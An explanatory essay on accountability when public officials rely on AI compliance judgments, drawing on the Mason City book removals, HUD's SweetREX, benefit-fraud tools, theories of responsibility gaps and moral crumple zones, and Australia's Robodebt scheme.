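# Responsibility When Public Officials Rely on AI-Generated Compliance Judgments

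## What an AI compliance judgment is and how officials use it

An AI compliance judgment is a verdict or score from an AI system on whether a person, project or act complies with a rule. Public officials use these judgments to choose which tax returns to audit, which benefit claims to reopen, which grant payments to question and which regulations to repeal. An official usually still signs the decision. If the judgment was wrong, the official who signed may never have seen the evidence, and the firm that wrote the software may have had no contact with the citizen affected.

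The school district in Mason City, Iowa, provides a small, well-documented example. In May 2023 the state's governor signed Senate File 496, which required school libraries to hold only books that were "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Schmidt's *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (2023) quotes the district's assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, as saying it was "simply not feasible to read every book". Staff instead listed commonly challenged books, narrowed the list to those in their libraries that had been challenged over sexual content, and asked ChatGPT whether each contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They entered about 50 titles, according to Pendharkar's *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (2023), and removed the 19 for which ChatGPT answered "yes".

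Exman told Popular Science that the district's teacher librarian looked over the 19 titles and found none of them surprising (*School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*). Staff then tried to find the offending passage in each book. They used review sites for 13 of the titles and detailed summaries or the books themselves for the other six, and they put three back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash*, 2023). Exman later wrote that the three went back "because A.I. was wrong". So about one flagged title in six was a mistake, and staff caught these mistakes only by checking for the passages, after the librarian's review had missed them.

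### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool is a set of coded rules. A programmer turns a statute into conditions (if household income exceeds the limit, refuse), and the software applies them. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 government uses by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes rules-based systems as long-standing, the use of machine learning as selective and the use of generative AI as limited. Coded rules give the official a yes or no and, in principle, the exact line of code that produced it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace an odd result from a conventional database query step by step. But the official does not usually see how the statute was interpreted. Somebody had to decide what counts as income and over which weeks,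 and few caseworkers ever open the code that contains those decisions. If that person misread the statute, the software repeats the mistake in every case the rule affects.

A statistical risk score estimates, from past cases, how likely a new case is to contain a fault. The official gets a number, a rank or a flag. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 benefit claims contain an error, and that a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, so nearly three in four flagged claims are sound, even though the model's error rates look respectable. A score is therefore a reason to examine a case, but it does not establish that the case contains a fault. An official who opens a flagged file cannot see these figures, who chose the cut-off for flagging, or whether the past investigations behind the training data were fair.

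Language models take a rule and a question in ordinary words and return a verdict with reasons. The result reads like a colleague's memo, which is much of its appeal. But a language model generates both the verdict and the explanation as likely continuations of the text so far. This process does not guarantee that the stated reasons, even if they are good ones, are the reasons that produced the verdict.

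In Mason City, for example, staff typed in titles, so no answer was based on a fresh reading of the book. When a newspaper asked ChatGPT the district's question about *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's book on high school football, it got a tidy account of football and small-town Texas and the conclusion that the book had no explicit sexual content. The district's screenshots showed "yes" to the same prompt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Popular Science asked about all 19 titles and got "explicit or sexual content" for only four, but it worded the question differently, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one could process the whole book, but its explanation would still be generated text that someone has to check against the pages.

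The district also discarded part of the tool's output. ABC 6 News' *Mason City schools using A.I. to comply with state law* reports that Exman described nearly every reply as a "yes but" answer, with a caveat about literary purpose. The statute made no allowance for the caveat, and the district recorded only the "yes".

### Whose compliance the tool judges

Many tools judge people or organizations outside government. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gives out roughly $77 billion a year in grants. Its acting finance chief, Irving Dennis, told senators in July 2026 that he wanted AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a grantee makes to a vendor. HUD tried the tool on ten grantees and planned to launch it at the end of September, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Housing and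 technology experts worried that small grantees could not afford to contest the tool's errors.

Other tools judge the government's own actions, often before it takes them. South Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals and checks them against procurement rules. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that it achieves 99.9% compliance. Procurement suits such a tool because it has detailed rules and a large store of past documents. Judging whether a regulation goes further than its statute allows is much harder. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, staff had to treat the tool's recommendations as presumptively correct and justify any disagreement in writing. Disagreeing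 with the tool therefore took employees more time than agreeing with it.

One HUD employee said the tool made several errors, including on whether language fell outside the statute, according to The Daily Beast. HUD's spokesperson replied that the aim was to add to staff judgment, not replace it. Planning documents listed *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, among the criteria for "determining compliance". Speaking to FedScoop, a former Labor Department source questioned how an AI tool could apply a ruling so open to interpretation.

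Mason City is another example, since the district was judging the books on its own shelves. This difference affects how likely errors are to be caught. A claimant whom a tool wrongly marks as ineligible gets a letter and has good reason to object. Pupils who lose a book, or tenants who lose a protection when an agency repeals a rule, typically get no letter. *Friday Night Lights* did have someone to object to its removal, because its author was alive and complained to a newspaper.

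### Where governments use such tools now

Tax is the best-documented field. In a 2024 OECD survey, 79% of the member countries using AI applied it to tax enforcement and compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025); Greece, for instance, compares satellite images to find unreported buildings. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) shows that AI use among tax authorities more than doubled in five years, with the strongest uptake in detecting fraud and evasion.

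Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have also paid for technology that flags problems in food-assistance cases. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to cover part of the benefit bill. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, so states have a financial stake in what these tools flag.

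Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which a model selects claims for review and staff make all decisions. Both statements can be true, because staff decide whether to refer a claim for investigation, even though the model's output determines which claims they review.

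The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most are probably not compliance judgments, since the list includes chatbots and summarisers. A better guide is the 445 uses that agencies class as "high-impact", meaning the output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information on managing risk. The definition also gives agencies some latitude. Between 2024 and 2025 they downgraded 32 uses from the category that carries extra safeguards, explaining in over half of these cases that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

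The OECD reports that 35 of the 36 member countries with data (all but the United States and Germany) use AI somewhere in government. Only 14 countries require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audit afterwards.

### One case file, from data to appeal

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an unemployment agency, where an AI tool can recommend outcomes to reviewing officers, pick out possible wrongdoers for audit, or automate parts of the application. A hypothetical case at such an agency illustrates where an error could be stopped. A claimant's former employer reports the same final wage payment twice, and the second entry looks like undeclared earnings.

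The employer's payroll clerk could catch this, and so could the agency's data staff if they checked for duplicates. It can be hard to establish later whether anyone ran such a check. The inspector general for US tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inconsistently tracked its data-quality checks on high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

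Next the tool flags the claim as a probable overpayment. The supplier could have tested the tool on duplicate records, and the manager who bought it could have asked for that test or set a higher cut-off. The manager may depend heavily on the supplier. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed federal AI uses with a known developer.

The flag goes to a reviewer, the official who checks the machine's output before or after it takes effect. The reviewer can open the wage record and telephone the employer, so this is the most promising place to stop the error if there is time. Reviewers do notice faults. A member of Congress said that US Department of Veterans Affairs employees had reported incorrect information from claims-processing tools (Robles 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). But an Agriculture Department IT manager called keeping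 a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was speaking of AI agents in general and wanted tight limits on what they could do, but the staff shortage also applies to case review. Software is also taking on steps after the flag. The IRS is piloting an agent for "rote" work on possible fraud cases (FedScoop 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*).

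The signatory, the official in whose name the agency issues the decision, often sees a summary and a note that somebody has reviewed the file. The signatory can send the file back, but the summary may give no reason to. The agency then writes to the claimant, who can spot the duplicate at once if the letter names the employer, the week and the amount, but not if it states only "undeclared earnings".

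The last stage is the appeal, where a tribunal can look at the evidence afresh. The tribunal hears only the cases that people appeal, and correcting one file does not stop the tool from misreading others. Haim similarly argues that legal review concentrates on individual errors and tends to miss systemic ones.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People could give different but correct answers about who was responsible for the wrong decision in that file, because "responsible" has at least five meanings.

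- **Causal responsibility** means that someone's act or omission helped to bring the result about. The payroll clerk has it, and so does the engineer whose model counted one wage twice. It does not require fault.
- A **duty of office** is a task that comes with a post, whether or not anything goes wrong. The reviewer had a duty to examine the wage record.
- **Accountability** is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The head of the agency or the minister may owe this to a legislature without ever having seen the file.
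- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate or be punished for a wrong. It may rest on the agency as a body, with no individual paying anything.
- **Blame** is the judgment that someone did wrong and deserves reproach. It may settle on the signatory, whose name is on the letter.

Each of these people can truthfully point to another. Theorists describe two problems that start this way. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of blaming anyone for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. A responsibility gap occurs when nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires.

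AI tools can also increase frontline workers' individual responsibility while leaving them to correct the tools' mistakes, according to *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a survey of state and local uses in the United States.

In Mason City, ChatGPT's wrong answers led to the three mistaken removals only because Exman's rule was that a "yes" took a book off the shelf and the legislature had given schools about three months to comply. Bissinger blamed both the law and the district's use of AI. According to Iowa Starting Line, a school board would get a written warning for a first violation, and for a second, the superintendent or the employee responsible would face a hearing that could end in the loss of a teaching licence. Those penalties were for keeping a forbidden book, so an official who wrongly removed a permitted one did not risk them. Exman told Popular Science that the district's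 goal was "a defensible process".

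## Four accounts of how responsibility becomes unclear

When a public agency wrongly refuses a claim and nobody seems to answer for it, the explanation may be the problem of many hands or a responsibility gap. Researchers also describe diffusion of responsibility, in which people try less hard because others are checking too, and the moral crumple zone, in which someone who had little power to prevent the error gets the blame. The four are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

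A hypothetical case helps distinguish the four accounts. A woman applies for housing support and, while her claim is pending, begins fostering two children. The law excludes fostering allowances from the income the agency counts. Her allowance comes monthly from a charity that also employs staff, and the payment record shows only the charity's name, the date and the amount. An AI system trained on earlier claims classifies the payments as wages and recommends refusing her claim.

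The agency refused a woman who had a legal right to the money, even though all five parties acted reasonably. The supplier had tested the system on 20,000 old claims and told the agency that it wrongly recommended refusal in 200 of them. None of those claims had this pattern of payments. The agency's buyer ran a pilot, in which the system made fewer mistakes than staff working alone. The manager required a person to check every recommended refusal and allowed half an hour for each. The reviewer saw what looked like a salary and wrote to ask the woman about it, but she was in hospital and missed the 14-day deadline. The signatory read the file, noted the unanswered letter and signed a refusal that listed the payments and explained how to appeal.

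### Psychological diffusion

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people do less when they believe others could act instead. The classic experiment is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), which began from a newspaper report that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later researchers disputed that report.

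Each student in the experiment sat alone in a small room and took part in a discussion over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The other voices were recordings. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn began to choke and beg for help until his microphone cut out. The student could not tell what any other listener was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student thought were listening and timed how long she took to leave the room for help.

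| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Sought help before the voice cut out | Average time to seek help | Chance that at least one person in such a group seeks help by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the paper's formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one person helps and *n* is the number of people present. By the time the voice cut out, five listeners were no more likely than one to have got the victim help, and they were slower. At 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance that anyone in a group of five had helped was zero. The groups were small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

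Those who stayed put were not indifferent; many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in. Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said it had made no difference to them. If officials are similar, an agency will learn little by asking its reviewers whether a second check makes them less careful.

A later meta-analysis, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and among people who were not strangers. In one experiment reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with other people. When he was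 large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

An odd entry in a benefit file is not dramatic, and the supplier's testers never see the reviewer at work. Both facts suggest a strong effect. But a reviewer and a signatory may well be colleagues, which suggests a weaker one. Unlike the students, they also have an assigned duty to check. The experiments therefore give a reason to doubt that two checks catch twice as much as one, but they do not provide an estimate of the shortfall.

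Diffusion does not explain the fostering case, because nobody in it reduced their effort. It would be an explanation if the reviewer had skipped the letter because they assumed the signatory would query the payments. The remedy then would be to make one named person responsible for establishing what each payment is, and to tell that person that nobody else will do it.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands can arise even when everyone is attentive. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible, because a minister may have had no part in the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the clerk who objected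 like the one who did the damage. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in 1996. She described three more barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. In the fostering case, saying "the computer got it wrong" would be true, but it would end the inquiry before anyone asked why the payment record did not distinguish an allowance from a wage.

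AI changes who contributes to a decision. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) draws on research into public administration to argue that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private firms, and the public rarely sees what they do. Agencies also reuse each other's data, so a citizen whose record is wrong may not know which agency to ask for a correction.

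Many small faults can add up to a serious wrong. If the supplier had skipped one test, the manager had set a tight deadline and the reviewer had hurried, each could truthfully say that their own lapse would not have been enough to cause the wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that liability based on individual fault deals poorly with this kind of harm. A better remedy is to record who decided what, so that an investigator can see the lapses together, and to make the agency as a whole correct the decision. But this account does not explain the fostering case, because none of the five people involved was at fault.

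### The responsibility gap

Someone who asserts a responsibility gap holds that even a perfect record would not reveal a blameworthy person, because there is none. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made this argument about machines that continue to learn while in use. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
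2. With a learning machine, nobody has enough knowledge or control to meet that condition.
3. So it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for what the machine does.

The manual for an ordinary machine establishes who has control of it. The manufacturer specifies what the machine does, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that changes its own rules has no fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that overall waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted that wait. An engineer also cannot inspect a neural network and read off the rule it has learned.

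This second premise is weaker for a tool that the supplier trains once and freezes, because staff can at least test a fixed system on old files. Officials can also escape blame when no learning system is involved, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's income.

The argument often does not fit officials who use AI compliance judgments, because they can refuse to adopt an output even though they cannot predict it. The first premise still holds for them, since it would be unfair to blame an official for something she could neither know nor affect. The second is doubtful, because she already has the output when she acts and needs to know whether it is correct rather than predict it. Similarly, an official cannot predict what an anonymous letter will allege, but she is responsible if she stops somebody's benefit because of it.

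The signatory also has control, at least by the test in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019). By that test, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Himmelreich argues that a military commander who cannot control which target an autonomous weapon chooses still controls the risk of wrongful harm, provided that not deploying the weapon was a real option. A signatory has more control than that commander because her signature, which is the order, determines the particular refusal as well as the general risk of one.

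In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias calls it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the software is meant for places without an expert, and adds that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. His concern applies to governments too. An agency that buys a tool because it is short of staff may give its reviewers only three minutes for each file, which makes their power to refuse of little use. But someone set that limit, and if they knew how it would affect the checks and had an alternative, they are to blame and there is no responsibility gap.

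In the fostering case, the reviewer and the signatory both had control but lacked one fact, which the reviewer had made a reasonable attempt to get. A caseworker with the same record and no AI might well have made the same mistake. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, holds that a responsibility gap exists only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. By that definition, the refusal is probably the kind of ordinary, blameless error that benefit offices made long before AI.

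Königs doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps occur, though he does not deny that they exist. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to assess the risks is to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable the vehicle was. A gap could therefore arise only where everyone took due care. He asks those who argue for such gaps to say what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with a conventional machine. He also rejects the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people could still be blamed.

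Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denying that technology creates any gap and treating responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new machines. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, criticizes Königs from the opposite side, arguing that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their disagreement is partly about the word "gap". Königs accepts that if it means a problematic absence of responsibility, his claim becomes that there are no responsibility gaps.

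His argument about incentives seems right, but it depends heavily on what "due care" means. Engineers and courts have long experience of what careful bridge-building involves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, answering a similar argument, point out that whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the question in dispute. Until someone does, a supplier and a buyer can both sincerely claim to have been careful.

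### Four gaps instead of one

Responsibility can also become unclear in ways other than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that the other three can occur with systems that do not learn. The fostering case shows signs of all four.

- A **culpability gap** means that nobody is legitimately open to blame. The claimant may find this frustrating, but it does not stop the agency from paying her.
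- A **moral accountability gap** means that people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. The reviewer can point to the payments and the unanswered letter, but cannot say why the system classed the payments as wages.
- A **public accountability gap** means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the agency may be unable to tell a legislature how many other foster carers it has refused.
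- An **active responsibility gap** means that people do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. After the claimant wins her appeal, all five may think that finding the other foster carers is somebody else's job.

The last gap is probably the most damaging here, and blaming someone would do little to close it. The agency needs to assign the search to someone and give that person access to the supplier's data. Explainable software would help with the second gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for closing all four. Compensation without proof of fault would get money to the claimant, but they warn that relying on it alone can draw attention away from prevention.

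The paper's own proposal is a design standard called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, such as a legislature's reason for disregarding fostering allowances. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and has the capacity to fulfil that role. The paper leaves much of the detail to future work, and an agency would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

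### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a newspaper reports on the fostering case and the agency responds by disciplining the signatory. Someone has now been blamed, but it is the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, even though they had limited control over what it did. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

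Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a later accident, in which an Uber car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. They think the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control, centred on the operator in the car.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) offers a way to recognise a crumple zone. Anyone an organisation holds accountable should have both discretion and an aversion to punishment, but people in a crumple zone are averse to punishment and have no discretion.

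This complicates the answer to Matthias. There is no responsibility gap for the signatory because she could have refused, but an agency would give the same reason to justify making her the scapegoat. Whether blaming her is fair depends on whether she could have used her power to refuse. An official has less discretion than her job title suggests if she must defend every disagreement in writing, as HUD staff had to with SweetREX, or if she never sees the underlying record. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, makes refusing even harder.

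Too little blame and misplaced blame therefore need different remedies. Where nobody is answerable, the agency has to give someone a duty in advance, along with the knowledge and power to carry it out. Where the wrong person is blamed, it has to move the blame to whoever set the working conditions, or change those conditions. An agency that adds a signature line to a form may appear to have made someone answerable, but if the signer lacks time and authority, it has only created misplaced blame. A responsibility gap can also lead to a crumple zone without anyone planning it, because people who find nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this risk from the philosopher John Danaher.

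In the fostering case there is nobody earlier in the process to discipline either. The agency should pay the claimant, take no action against the signatory, and change how it records payments from charities.

### A framework for bureaucracies

Government offices had ways of allocating responsibility before they had computers. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up some discretion and follow the rules, and in return bear little personal blame for decisions that comply with them. Responsibility then passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. Bureaucracies spread responsibility deliberately, which is legitimate as long as they reassign it to someone who answers to the public.

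AI interferes with the reassignment when people treat the system itself as responsible. Schmitz and Bryson call the result an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have attributed moral agency to something that cannot have it. A bureaucracy controls its members partly through their lasting aversion to losing rank, pay or liberty. A software operator can delete or rewrite such an aversion in a machine, so punishing the machine achieves nothing. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions by the people who build the technology and the institutions that deploy it, and are not an inevitable effect of AI.

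Their framework has three rules. The first is to keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI, including the parts that vendors and consultants contribute. The second is to make sure people can verify the system's outputs in the setting where they use them. The third is to introduce AI only where it does not impair either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, carrying out legislation faithfully and providing long-term stability.

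The second rule does not require anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy, on the loose assumption that its inputs are legislation and its outputs are readable. That seems too optimistic for compliance judgments. The file contains nothing a reviewer could compare with a risk score, and it takes many cases to find out whether a cut-off was sensible. Checking every output also uses up the staff time that the tool was meant to save. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test it in a working agency.

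The third rule does point to a problem that the other accounts miss. If twenty caseworkers judged cases separately, one might know that the charity places foster children. A single system removes that chance and repeats the misreading for every carer the charity pays. Under the second rule, Schmitz and Bryson allow verification "within some prespecified range of certainty". The agency would therefore have to decide, before deploying the system, how sure a reviewer must be that a payment is a wage. If the record cannot support that degree of certainty, the system should not recommend refusals based on it.

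## How public organisations spread and shift blame

Some people in real agencies try to escape blame, unlike anyone in the fostering case, and automating a compliance check can help them. Scholars of public administration have traced how software moves the power to decide away from caseworkers, and political scientists have studied how officeholders arrange for others to be blamed. Both lines of research have implications for which agencies will adopt a tool and who will suffer when it fails. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a test case for these implications.

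### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has considerable discretion in applying the rules. Such officials once handled Dutch student grants. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused to support a student who had arrived by car.

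Computers narrowed this discretion in stages. By the early 1980s the official was still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later the students entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a "system-level bureaucracy", in which staff build systems, manage production or handle complaints, and nobody decides routine cases.

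Discretion passes to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn a statute into code and choose which databases to connect. The Dutch student finance system, for instance, contained a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court did not accept.

On this account, automation comes first to large, centralised agencies, such as those handling benefits, tax and traffic fines, that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure. It also depends on lawyers and system designers who favour it, and managers who want the efficiency. The prediction about blame is less explicit, but the designers can be expected to attract little scrutiny when something goes wrong. Courts review individual decisions, whereas the designers' choices are closer to legislation, and the Dutch changes were made without open political debate.

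Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) note in *Automated Discretion* that software engineers and data analysts still work under the formal authority of ministers and senior managers, who must approve each new application or link between databases. A minister therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming the programmers, even though the minister may have understood very little of what they proposed.

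### Delegation, rules and presentation

Much of the research on blame avoidance comes from the political scientist Christopher Hood. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three strategies. "Agency" strategies limit an officeholder's formal responsibility, usually by delegating the work to another body. "Policy" strategies remove discretion, so that the officeholder can say the rules left no choice. "Presentational" strategies try to shape public perception through spin, excuses and justifications. Only presentational strategies are much use once a scandal has begun, because the other two have to be in place beforehand.

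An AI compliance judgment can serve all of these purposes. A supplier can take the blame for errors, a uniform rule can replace a judgment that someone might criticise, and a spokesperson can call a mistake a technical fault. Hood's account implies that a tool will appeal most to officials who often get blamed for individual decisions, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Bovens and Zouridis would expect the same agency to buy the same tool to get through its cases cheaply. How the agency treats evidence of error is a better guide to its motives than the purchase. Managers who only want efficiency should want to know when the tool is wrong, since errors cost money to correct, while those who want protection from blame may prefer not to know.

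Hood and colleagues also tested their expectation that officeholders under attack retreat in stages, first denying that there is a problem, then admitting the problem but denying responsibility, and admitting both only when they have to. They studied two failures in school-leaving exams. In Scotland in 2000, some 16,700 candidates had missing or incomplete results after exam boards merged and a new computer system was introduced. In England in 2002, exam boards had altered grade boundaries. The researchers coded about 100 days of coverage in half a dozen newspapers and found that the responses loosely fitted the expected sequence. Ministers took between two and three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility.

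Delegation did not protect those ministers very well. In England, the chair of the exam regulator left on 27 September 2002, and the education secretary resigned less than a month later. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that delegation delays the consequences for a minister more than it prevents them. Hood also argues in *The Blame Game* that blame can be useful because it can help establish who is responsible.

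### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with annual income figures held by the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply pay records, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. This calculation did not use machine learning. By November 2019 the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

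Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified benefit, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect the payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$0 | A$2,000 |
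| Wages after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on actual wages | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | A$50 | None claimed |

She received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging makes it look as if she got A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, which produces a false debt of A$5,850. The method would have worked for someone with the same wage all year, but people with a steady wage seldom need unemployment benefit, so the people most likely to be checked were those whose income varied and for whom the method was least reliable.

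Before Robodebt, compliance staff often got missing pay records from employers. Robodebt left that job to the person who received the letter, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. Anyone who didn't answer could end up with a debt based on their average income. This moved the burden of proof from the government to the claimant without any change in the law. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described people "trying to prove their innocence against a system that assumed guilt". One of them, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

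### Where the legal advice stopped

Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation, and Human Services made the payments. In November 2014, before the robodebt scheme started, government lawyers advised Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The public inquiry found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

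Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but, as SBS News reported from the inquiry's hearings, never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. Another department had the answer to that question. A January 2015 brief to Marise Payne, the human services minister, mentioned that the law might need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet that year stated that no new legislation was necessary.

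Social Services finally sought advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, in 2018. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports that the firm's draft was described as potentially "catastrophic". The department never had the draft finalised. Its secretary, the most senior official, said she did not learn of it until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Leaving unfavourable advice in draft is an effective way to avoid blame, because officials can carry on without having formally received it.

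The scheme ended after the Federal Court ruled against it in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June (summarised in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024)).

### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, published its findings in 2023, and its *Report* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

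Holmes criticised several ministers. Morrison was social services minister when the proposal went to Cabinet. He had been told in an earlier briefing that it would need new legislation, and he did not ask why that warning had disappeared. Holmes concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. She found that Alan Tudge, human services minister when public criticism grew in 2017, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage complaints. Stuart Robert, a later minister, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with figures he knew could not be right. He told the inquiry that ministers have to support Cabinet decisions in public. Holmes replied that this duty does not cover knowingly making false statements.

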